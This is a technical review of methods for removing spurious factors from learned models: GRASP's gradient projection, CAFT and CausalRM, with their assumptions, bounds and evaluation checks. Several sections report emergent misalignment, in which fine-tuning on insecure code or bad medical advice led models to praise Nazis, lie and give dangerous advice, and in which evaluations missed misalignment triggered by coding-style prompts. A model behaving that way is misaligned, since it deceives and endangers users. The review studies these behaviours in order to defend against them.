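Yang and colleagues also trained policies with the reward models. On out-of-distribution mathematics problems, the policy trained with CausalRM answered 89.6% correctly, compared with 83.1% for the standard reward model and 88.5% for GoalRM. The policy trained with InfoRM scored only 49.9%, and it often produced incomplete solutions without the required final answer. InfoRM's own accuracy on preference pairs was within a point of the standard model's. In dialogue, an AI judge preferred the CausalRM policy in 51.3% of out-of-distribution comparisons with the standard policy,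 preferred the standard policy in 16.1%, and rated the rest as ties. Two other AI judges gave similar results.

These gains are better evidence than accuracy on fixed pairs, but each task used only one starting policy. Yang and colleagues measured the reward models' sensitivity to length and to the prefix, not that of the trained policies, and did not measure confidence. The dialogue policy could therefore have become more confident or more flattering in ways that the AI judges also favour.

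## Removing a spurious factor learned in fine-tuning: GRASP

Supervised fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on example responses for one task. These examples often share a tone or attitude that the task doesn't need, so the model can learn spurious features directly from them, rather than indirectly through a reward model. GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), a method from 2026, looks for the shared factor in the model's weight changes, without labels, and then repeats the training with that factor blocked.

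### Emergent misalignment as a spurious correlation

The main test case is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The original experiment had two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code, and in the other the user asked for the insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made the model broadly misaligned, and Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational request explains the insecure code without any malice.

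Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, the paper that introduces GRASP, treat this as a spurious correlation. The curator's intention determines both the task, which is writing vulnerable code, and a persona, which is the kind of character the model writes as. The task takes the place of s and the malicious persona the place of z. For a prompt x and response y, they write

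P(y | x) = Σ_p P(y | x, p) · P(p | x),

where p runs over personas. In a pretrained model P(p | x) depends on the prompt, so a child's question brings out a teacher and a security question an engineer. They argue that fine-tuning raises the probability of the malicious persona for every prompt, including prompts unlike the training data.

Every example in the insecure dataset shows both the task and the persona, so overlap fails completely, as it does when every desk is in an office. GRASP therefore has to rely on an assumption about how strongly each changes the weights.

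The evidence for the persona account is mixed. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) found that pushing a 32-billion-parameter model's activations towards a misaligned persona tended to lower its loss on insecure code, while a random direction had almost no effect. That is consistent with the persona acting as a shortcut, although the push also lowered the loss on secure code, by somewhat less. The result from the educational control is also less clear than it first seemed. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt resembled the training prompts, while the version trained on secure code stayed near zero. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found no benefit from the educational framing in a 14-billion-parameter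 model, where 4.5% to 8.0% of answers were misaligned, against 1.8% to 5.2% for ordinary insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the cause of emergent misalignment as still contested.

### Deleting a direction from the activations

An earlier defence, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), comes from Casademunt and colleagues (2025). At each layer, a language model represents its input as a long list of numbers h, its activations, and a concept often corresponds to a direction d in that space. If d has length 1, CAFT replaces h with

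h − (d·h)d

at chosen layers throughout fine-tuning. The model then cannot use the concept to fit the training data. Drake and Eberstadt report that the directions come from principal component analysis or from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as many features of which few are active at once. With the first kind of direction, CAFT cut emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that a person has to interpret the features anew for each model.

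Gilligan-Lee and colleagues have two objections to this approach. First, someone must know in advance what to look for, and emergent misalignment came as a surprise. Second, deleting a direction removes a representation that the model may need for the task. For instance, information about attackers might help a model learn about security flaws.

The second objection is weaker for CAFT than for methods that delete the direction permanently, because CAFT deletes it only during training. The finished model can use the direction again, so the deletion limits only what the model could learn during training.

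### The three stages of GRASP

GRASP works with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small addition ΔW. The singular value decomposition writes this addition as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each part reads the signal along one input direction v, writes along one output direction u, and has strength σ. The method then has three stages:

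1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and keep the update ΔW for every adapted matrix.
2. Extract u₁ and v₁, the strongest pair of directions, from each update. Discard everything else that the model learned.
3. Start again from the pretrained model. At every step, replace each matrix's gradient g with g − (u₁ᵀgv₁)u₁v₁ᵀ, which removes the part of the gradient that lies along the extracted pair.

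For a 2 × 2 matrix, suppose the first run produces an update with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Its strongest part maps the first input to the first output. If a gradient in the second run has rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4), GRASP removes the 0.5, leaving (0, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4). In the largest experiment, GRASP applied this projection to 448 matrices. The projection takes little compute compared with fine-tuning twice.

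### Blocking the correlation and keeping the factor

GRASP holds u₁ᵀWv₁ fixed, which measures how strongly the matrix W turns signal along v₁ into output along u₁. If this number is 2 in the pretrained model and ordinary fine-tuning would raise it to 5, GRASP keeps it at 2. The model still represents the factor and can use it as much as before, but fine-tuning can't strengthen the link from v₁ to u₁. Deleting v₁ from the activations would instead set the signal along v₁ to zero for as long as the deletion was applied.

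However, the constraint is narrow. In the 2 × 2 example, the entry 0.2 still connects the second input to the first output, and 0.1 still connects the first input to the second output. A model could therefore learn to produce the persona in response to another signal, or pass the persona's signal on by another route.

The fine-tuning optimiser, AdamW, also rescales gradients after the projection, which could bring back part of what GRASP removed. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured this in a smaller model, the extracted direction's share of each update's size fell from 0.72 to 0.015 on average, so the constraint held. This does not rule out the other routes.

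### The assumptions and the bound

The theory treats ΔW as proportional to the sum of the gradients from N training examples, each with a spurious part and a task part. It makes three assumptions:

- The spurious factor is coherent. Its part of every gradient is a·u_z v_zᵀ, with the same directions each time and a positive strength a that varies between examples around an average A.
- The task is complex. Its average gradient M is spread about evenly over r directions, so no single direction is stronger than ‖M‖/√r, where ‖M‖ is the overall size of M. The variation around this average has a typical size of at most τ.
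- The spurious factor is surprising. A is much larger than both ‖M‖ and τ/√N.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues defend the last assumption by noting that gradients are large where the data surprise the model. A pretrained model can already write code, but it doesn't expect every programmer to be hiding something. Under these assumptions they prove that

|u₁·u_z| · |v₁·v_z| ≥ 1 − 2‖M‖/(A√r) − O(τ/(A√N)).

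The left side is 1 if GRASP has found the spurious directions exactly. More data shrinks the last term but not the middle one. If the spurious part is five times the size of the task part and the task has 16 directions, the middle term is 2/(5 × 4) = 0.1, and the guarantee is 0.9 with enough data.

The weight updates in the experiments give a much weaker guarantee. On average, σ₁ was 2.3 times σ₂ on medical advice and 2.8 times on political text. Even if the strongest direction were purely the spurious factor and all the others purely the task, the bound would be only about 1 − 2/2.3 = 0.13 for medical advice and 0.29 for political text.

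### When the bound says nothing

If the assumptions fail, the right side of the inequality can be negative, which makes the bound vacuous. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call this "a feature, not a bug", because the method "correctly does not identify a factor that is not spuriously dominant". That is true of the theorem but not of the algorithm, which does not check the assumptions. It extracts the strongest direction from every update and blocks it, whatever that direction represents.

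Suppose an update has a spurious part of strength 1 and a task part of total size 3, and the two don't overlap. If the task is simple and lies in one direction, that direction is the strongest, so GRASP would block the task and leave the spurious factor in place. If the task is spread evenly over 16 directions, each has strength 3/√16 = 0.75, so the spurious direction is the strongest and GRASP blocks it, as intended. The bound is vacuous in both cases (−5 and −0.5), so a user can't tell from it which case applies.

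The paper suggests two safeguards. The first is to look for a clear gap between σ₁ and the other singular values. But in the simple-task example σ₁ is three times σ₂, a larger gap than the average in either measured experiment. A gap shows that one direction dominates, but not what that direction represents. The second safeguard is to inspect the directions and judge whether they are worth removing, which reintroduces some of the human interpretation that GRASP was meant to avoid.

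Work on monitoring fine-tuned models gives some reason to expect that the top direction of the weight change encodes the task. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that the principal directions encode the main capabilities introduced by fine-tuning. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) cites earlier work linking these directions to newly acquired behaviours. A persona is also a new behaviour, so these findings do not settle whether the top direction encodes the task or the persona.

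The order in which models learn also fits poorly with the third assumption. Schreiber and Goldstein saved models at intervals during training on insecure code. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had on average learned 93% of the task before the misalignment was detectable. A factor that dominates the gradients should appear earlier. It could still be building up in the weights before it affects behaviour, and Nadaf found some support for this. The first training step on insecure code pushes a model towards misaligned answers more than a step on the educational version does, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions shared.

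Blocking the wrong direction may do limited damage, since an adapter with many directions can learn the task through the others. Good task performance after GRASP is therefore weak evidence that the blocked direction was not part of the task. Applying GRASP to a simple, harmless task or to the educational code would test this directly, but Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report neither experiment.

### Results on insecure code

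The first experiment used a 32-billion-parameter coding model and 100 answers to each of eight general questions. The task score is the percentage of 1,000 held-out coding prompts that the model answered with vulnerable code. It was 39.9% before fine-tuning. The "labelled direction" rows use the same kind of gradient projection as GRASP, but take the direction from answers that a judge labelled as aligned or misaligned. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

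| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only (%) | Misaligned, all answers (%) | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5 | – | 84.8 |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | – | 87.3 |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

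GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and, after three epochs, kept 97% of the task-score gain from ordinary fine-tuning. The starting misalignment rate of 59.1% overstates the problem, because at least 55 of those percentage points come from incoherent answers. Nadaf describes the standard scoring for emergent misalignment as counting only coherent answers, so 4.0% is the better starting point. CAFT's best result of 0.5% would be four answers in 800, so GRASP's advantage over CAFT is clearer on the task than on misalignment.

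After two epochs, GRASP's task score was still 7.7 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning, which had also run for about two epochs. The blocked directions may therefore have been useful for part of the task, which the model needed another epoch to learn without them.

The run using the labelled direction relapsed in its second epoch, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues think the model found new directions for the persona. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) found the same kind of relapse in *BLOCK-EM*, where they penalised fine-tuning for strengthening 20 internal features that control misalignment. The penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average over six domains, but misalignment gradually returned with more epochs of training. They traced the relapse mainly to other features in the same layer, and blocking those as well kept the rate lower. GRASP showed no relapse in three epochs, but its constraint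 doesn't block every way the model could learn the persona, so a longer run would be a useful test.

The labelled comparison also changes more than the labels, because GRASP takes a separate pair of directions from every matrix. The experiment has no control that blocks a random or second-strongest pair at each matrix, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect depends on having found the persona.

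### Medical advice and political drift

The other two experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In one, the training data were 7,049 conversations in which an assistant gives subtly wrong medical advice. In the other, they were 3,407 financial Reddit posts, 70% right-leaning and the rest neutral. Political drift is the change in a score for answers on topics such as healthcare and immigration, where 0 is left-leaning, 0.5 is neutral or mixed, and 1 is right-leaning. A language-model judge gave the task scores, from 0 to 5. Both ablation methods delete GRASP's own directions from the activations.

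| Method | Medical: misaligned (%) | Medical: task score | Political: drift | Political: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7 | 2.28 | 0.137 | 0.77 |
| Ablation during training | 1.3 | 2.85 | 0.123 | 0.87 |
| Ablation after training | 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.080 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5 | 2.28 | 0.061 | 0.99 |

GRASP cut misalignment about fivefold on the medical data and left the task score unchanged. Ablation after training reduced misalignment slightly more, but the model then engaged with only a third of the medical questions. Ablation during training gave the best medical task score, which is evidence against the argument that deleting a representation harms the task.

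The medical experiment also doesn't fit neatly into the division between s and z. The task score rewards bad advice in the style of the training data, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues concede that this task and the misalignment "cannot be cleanly separated". A reckless persona may be part of what produces such advice, in which case its correlation with the task is not merely spurious.

In the political experiment, fine-tuning made the model worse at the task it was supposed to teach. The original model scored 1.69 on financial content, ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 0.77, and GRASP recovered about a quarter of the loss. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues partly attribute the low score to the casual style of Reddit posts. The strongest direction could be that style rather than the political slant, since removing the style would plausibly improve both columns. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows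 how easily a surface property can mislead in this area. Misaligned models seemed to recover after a few good examples, but differences in response length largely explained the recovery.

### Related tests by other researchers

No independent replication of GRASP seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but Nadaf ran two similar experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model. For the first, he or she found a set of persona directions before any fine-tuning, by comparing the model's activations when it read the same text attributed to a reckless speaker and to a careful one. Deleting these directions from the activations during training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while deleting random directions left the rate at 27.5%. The model also no longer gave the bad advice it was trained to give. Removing the same directions from the weight gradients barely changed the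 rate of misaligned answers, which was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the removal.

This doesn't refute GRASP, which takes its directions from the weight update itself. Nadaf's second experiment is closer to GRASP. It took the directions shared by the weight updates of three misaligned models and stopped a new fine-tune from writing along them. The rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model became much less able to portray a competent villain on request. GRASP extracts a direction for each matrix from the same dataset it will train on, which may explain its larger effect.

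Drake and Eberstadt's results support that choice. The persona directions they found for code and for medical advice had a cosine similarity of only 0.27, where 1 would mean the same direction, and the directions for other pairs of datasets were less similar. A direction found on one dataset would therefore not work for all of them. When they deleted the persona direction from a model's activations during training on insecure code, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they deleted a random direction.

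They also found that steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona during training on bad medical advice raised misalignment from 24% to 50%, apparently because training compensated for the steering. GRASP adds no such steering, so it may avoid this problem.

### What eight questions can miss

All the misalignment rates for GRASP come from the same eight general questions, and such questions can miss a lot of misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25.0% when it was told to format its answer as Python code. The persona had become tied to prompts that resembled the training data, which conflicts with the idea that fine-tuning shifts the persona equally for every prompt. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues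 did not report a test with such cues, so a GRASP model that scores zero might still give misaligned answers when a question is presented as a coding task.

Domingues and colleagues built a wider benchmark of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. Fine-tuned models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate differed greatly in which of these behaviours had increased.

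### Defences that do not look for the factor

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares several simpler defences that do not identify the persona. Penalising departures from the original model's outputs prevented misalignment but also hindered harmless tasks that required new behaviour. The best overall method mixed in ordinary helpful answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did.

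Stopping fine-tuning early is even simpler. In five of the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment from insecure code, they could have stopped before it appeared and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Only two of their 12 open models became misaligned consistently. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, and GRASP was tested on smaller models. But early stopping requires a test for the unwanted behaviour, so it would miss a factor that no one had thought to measure. GRASP was designed for such factors, though in all three of its experiments the researchers already knew which factor they wanted to remove.

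## What the methods assume, and how the identification step fails

GRASP finds a spurious factor only if that factor dominates the weight updates. The earlier methods also depend on some difference between s and z and fail without it. The table compares ten of them. A method's theorem may not cover the version its developers tested, so the table has a separate column for that.

| Method | Data beyond inputs and labels | Assumed causal graph | What it identifies | Does a theorem cover the tested version? | What breaks it |
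|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSG | None | s causes y; s and z cause x and may be correlated | s as a block | No; inexact fit, and s too large for a one-to-one label function | Poor overlap; z informative about y once s is known |
| LaCIM | Environment labels | As CSG, with a confounder behind s and z | Each component of s and z | No; too few environments for the size of the networks | Environments too alike; y affecting z |
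| iCaRL | Environment labels | Factors may cause y or result from it | All factors, then the causes of y | Only with unlimited data and exact training | Factors left mixed; wrong independence tests |
| Paired views | Two views with the same content | Content may cause style | Content as a block | Closely in simulation, loosely for edited images | Edits that leave z unchanged |
| Unpaired domains (Kong and colleagues) | Domain labels, unlabelled test inputs | Content independent of style and of the domain | Content as a block | No; four domains where the theorem needs nine | Content that varies between domains |
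| IRM | Environment labels | Expected y given s is stable | A predictor, not the factors | No; linear theorem, nonlinear networks | Too few environments; changing base rates |
| SaCRL | Environment labels | One of three structures | A structure and a matching representation | No on Coloured MNIST or PACS | s a weaker predictor than z in training |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set with group labels | None stated | New weights on existing features | No theorem | s missing from the features |
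| CausalRM | None | s alone determines the reward | Intended to be s as a block | No; one pooled dataset where the theorem needs several environments | Spurious features that predict preference |
| GRASP | None | One intention behind both task and persona | The strongest direction in each weight update | Unknown; nobody checked the gradient assumptions | A task stronger than the spurious factor |

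### Where the asymmetry comes from

Pooled inputs and labels alone aren't enough to separate s from z. Lin and colleagues generalise their puzzle about shape and colour to prove that, whatever process produced the pooled data, another process could have produced exactly the same distribution with a different set of causal features, including some that were spurious in the original. A method therefore needs either data beyond the pooled inputs and labels or an assumption that excludes the second process.

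Some methods use extra data, such as environment labels, paired views or balanced sets. Others rely on an assumption. The CSG assumes that there is no arrow from z to y, and GRASP makes an assumption about which factor produces the larger gradients. CausalRM as trained has neither extra data nor an assumption of this kind, since Yang and colleagues' objective treats quality and length alike.

Lin and colleagues' experiments show how much environment labels can matter. They compared four methods on Coloured MNIST and on a mirror version in which colour determines the label. Each of the three methods without environment labels scored below 22% on one of the two datasets. IRM, which had the labels, scored 66.4% and 84.7%. For data without these labels, Lin and colleagues propose inferring the environments from another recorded variable, such as the time or place of each observation. This assumes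 that the variable carries the right information about how the spurious correlation changes, and it fails otherwise.

Without stronger assumptions, recovering every factor, along with the causal links among them, takes much more data. von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, prove that full recovery is possible with two different perfect interventions on each factor. A perfect intervention cuts a factor off from its usual causes, as when a photographer picks each background by tossing a coin. LaCIM's network for the Alzheimer's scans had 128 latent dimensions, which would require 256 environments under this theorem, and Sun and colleagues had two. Prediction demands less than full recovery because it needs only the block s.

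Real data rarely satisfy a method's assumptions exactly. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) shows that some published identification results fail under arbitrarily small departures from their assumptions. It also proves a more reassuring result for independent factors whose mixing function is close to a local isometry, meaning that it nearly preserves distances between neighbouring points. A spurious correlation makes s and z dependent, so this result doesn't apply to them.

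### How leakage raises training accuracy

A small example shows why a failed separation can look like a success. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The causal factor s has mean y and variance 1. The non-causal factor z has variance 0.25, and its mean is y in training but −y at test time. Given the label, s and z are independent.

Suppose the model learns s + a·z in place of s and predicts the sign of the result. In training, this mixture has mean (1 + a)y and variance 1 + 0.25a², so the accuracy is

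Φ((1 + a)/√(1 + 0.25a²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In the test, 1 − a replaces 1 + a.

| Leakage a | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 69% |
| 1 | 96% | 50% |
| 4 | 99% | 9% |

Training accuracy peaks at a = 4 because s is four times as noisy as z. Choosing among these models on held-out training data would select the one that does worst in the test.

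Liu and colleagues nevertheless chose their CSG models on held-out data from the training distribution. They justify this with their theorem, which assumes a good fit to that distribution. The example violates their causal graph, because z still carries information about the label once s is known. But blurred images can favour leakage in the same way even when the graph is correct.

### Small samples and imperfect training

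Even without blur, a finite sample may contain too little evidence against a mixture. Take the noiseless case from the discussion of the CSG, in which s and z have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let the label be s plus noise of variance 1. A rival model uses s + z as its causal factor. The right model's average advantage in log-likelihood is

½ ln(1 + (1 − ρ)/2) per example.

The evidence favours the right model by 20 to 1 on average after about 60 examples at ρ = 0.8, 600 at ρ = 0.98 and 12,000 at ρ = 0.999. A neural network can choose among far more than two mixtures, so it would need more examples than this.

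Training may also fail to find the best solution that the data allow. Behnam and Wang say SaCRL's objective has many local minima, and recommend at least ten random starts. IRM's results also vary widely between studies. Lin and colleagues measured 66.4% on Coloured MNIST, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while Behnam and Wang measured 21.3%, with a standard deviation of 13.2. The set-ups differ, and Behnam and Wang used only 5,000 images per training environment, but the 45-point gap shows that results depend heavily on factors other than the objective.

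Agreement between runs is weak evidence that training has found the correct causal structure. When Behnam and Wang left art out of the PACS training data, all five runs selected the same structure. In simulations where the best structure led the second-best by a similar margin, the selection was right only 65% of the time. They also simulated data that fitted none of the candidate structures and made the environments gradually more alike. SaCRL's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 57.2%, but at least four of the five runs still selected the same structure at every step.

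### Too few or too many latent dimensions

The modeller has to choose how many dimensions to give s and z. Shrestha and Fu note that earlier theorems on content and style assume the true dimensions are known, and that in practice people find them by trial and error. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues also assume the number of factors is known.

If the block for z is too small to describe the background, a model that must reconstruct the image does better by storing the rest in s, where the label model can use it. This could happen if backgrounds vary in hue and brightness but z has room for only one number. If the block for s is too small, the model has to drop information, and training on labels makes it drop whatever predicts the labels least. In the leakage example, a model with room for one number would keep s + 4z.

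Blocks that are too large cause different problems. If the style block can hold the whole image, the content encoder can output the same constant for every input. A constant has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of style, so it meets both of Shrestha and Fu's basic constraints although it contains no content. Their penalty on the number of style dimensions removes this solution, provided that both blocks are at least as large as the true ones. Spare dimensions in s are also harmful, because if the label function ignores them, no constraint prevents them from encoding z.

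There may not even be one correct number of latent factors. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an electrical circuit whose four factors are temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A two-factor model and a four-factor model can both describe the circuit correctly, and which is better depends on the task.

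### Inputs outside the training range

An encoder can separate the factors perfectly on the training data but mix them elsewhere. Suppose the input consists of x₁ = s + z² and x₂ = z, so that the correct encoder computes x₁ − x₂² to recover the causal factor s. In training, z lies between 0 and 2. Suppose also that a network fits the square exactly on that range but continues in a straight line with slope 4 beyond it, as networks made of piecewise linear units tend to do. At z = 10, it subtracts 4 + 4 × 8 = 36 instead of 100, so it outputs s + 64 instead of s.

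A failure in a simulation by Lu and colleagues probably has this cause. The label equals s, which has variance 1, and z is the label plus noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 100 in the test environment. A random neural network mixes s and z into ten observed numbers. The table gives the mean squared error of three methods.

| Method | Training | Test |
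|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.06 | 220.79 |
| iCaRL with an ordinary autoencoder | 0.26 | 1,174.96 |
| iCaRL | 0.29 | 28.16 |

iCaRL did far better in the test than the other two, although it had the highest training error. But a model that always answered zero would have had an error of about 1. Lu and colleagues had also plotted the recovered factors against the true ones and found that they matched, up to their order and a separate transformation of each. For a new input, iCaRL searches for factors from which its decoder can reproduce that input, and the decoder had no training on values of z anywhere near 100.

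The theorems help little here. Lu and colleagues' guarantee for new environments assumes unlimited data from a distribution that covers every value of the factors. Bing and colleagues' uniqueness result applies only to inputs that the mixing function can produce, so it does not cover a photograph with a sensor fault that the function cannot produce.

### Testing on held-out environments

With real data, nobody can compare the learned s with the true one, so researchers rely on indirect checks. The most common is to keep one environment out of training and measure accuracy there.

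Testing in a held-out environment detects leakage only if the spurious correlation changes enough. In the leakage example, suppose z has mean 0.5y in the held-out environment, so its link to the label is half as strong as in training. The model with a = 1 scores 91% there, and the clean model still scores 84%. The leaky model falls behind only when the mean of z drops below about 0.12y, or about 0.06y for a = 0.5. If the correlation weakens but stays above these thresholds, the held-out environment favours the leaky model, as the training data do.

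Researchers who choose settings by their accuracy in one environment, as Behnam and Wang did for SaCRL's penalty weight, need another environment for an independent test.

### Editing z

A more direct check is to change z in an input, leave s alone and see whether the prediction changes. In the leakage example, subtracting 2y from z turns a training input into a test input. The subtraction changes none of the clean model's predictions, but it changes 24% of the predictions made by the model with a = 0.5. The check therefore exposes leakage that testing on a held-out environment could easily miss.

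Testing a model by editing z requires knowing what z is and being able to change it without changing s. A model that passes a test with new backgrounds may still rely on lighting or camera angle. The edit can also change s by accident or produce an input outside the encoder's range, and either would make a good model look bad. These problems may explain why LaCIM did little better than chance on Sun and colleagues' composite photographs.

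An unchanged prediction also doesn't show that the representation is clean, because the final layer can cancel out any z in s′.

### Probing the causal part for z

Researchers can test the representation for leakage by training a second model, called a probe, to predict z from s′. As with the paired-view encoders, a high score does not prove leakage when s and z are correlated. In the leakage example, a linear probe on the true s already explains 40% of the variance of z in training, because both factors vary with the label.

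Probing separately within each label removes this effect in the example, and the clean model then scores zero. But the model with a = 0.5 scores only 6%, although leakage lowers its test accuracy by 15 points. On real data, even a clean s′ would score above zero if s and z were related within a class. This can happen, for instance, if cows on grass tend to have their heads down.

A linear probe can also miss z completely. If s and z are independent and each is +1 or −1, a representation made up of s and s·z has no linear relation to z, but multiplying the two recovers z. A nonlinear probe would find z, but it needs more data.

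Joshi and colleagues examined the scores that researchers use to report identification in simulations, where the true factors are known. They built representations by hand instead of training them, so any misleading result came from the score. All the common scores failed in at least one ordinary setting.

The mean correlation coefficient, which Sun and colleagues used for LaCIM, pairs each learned number with one true factor and averages the correlations. Joshi and colleagues found that it could reach 0.97 for mixed representations when the true factors were correlated. For example, if the true factors s and z have equal variance and the model learns s + 0.5z and z + 0.5s, the score is 0.89 when s and z are uncorrelated and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. The same mixing therefore looks smaller when the spurious correlation is stronger. The score also rises by chance when a representation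 has many numbers and the test has few examples. Joshi and colleagues' approximation gives a score of about 0.37 for 1,000 random numbers tested on 100 examples.

Another common score, DCI disentanglement, measures whether each learned number helps predict only one factor. It was perfect for a representation that had lost nine of ten factors. R² from a linear probe was the most reliable score because correlated factors and surplus dimensions did not distort it, but it also failed to reflect lost factors properly. R² also can't distinguish separated factors from a linear mixture of them if the probe receives the whole representation, so a test for leakage has to probe s′ alone.

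Lost factors also matter for the checks on real data. An s′ that is the same for every input passes the probe, because it contains no z, and passes the editing test, because no edit to the background changes the predictions made from it. Only its accuracy on the label shows that s is missing too.
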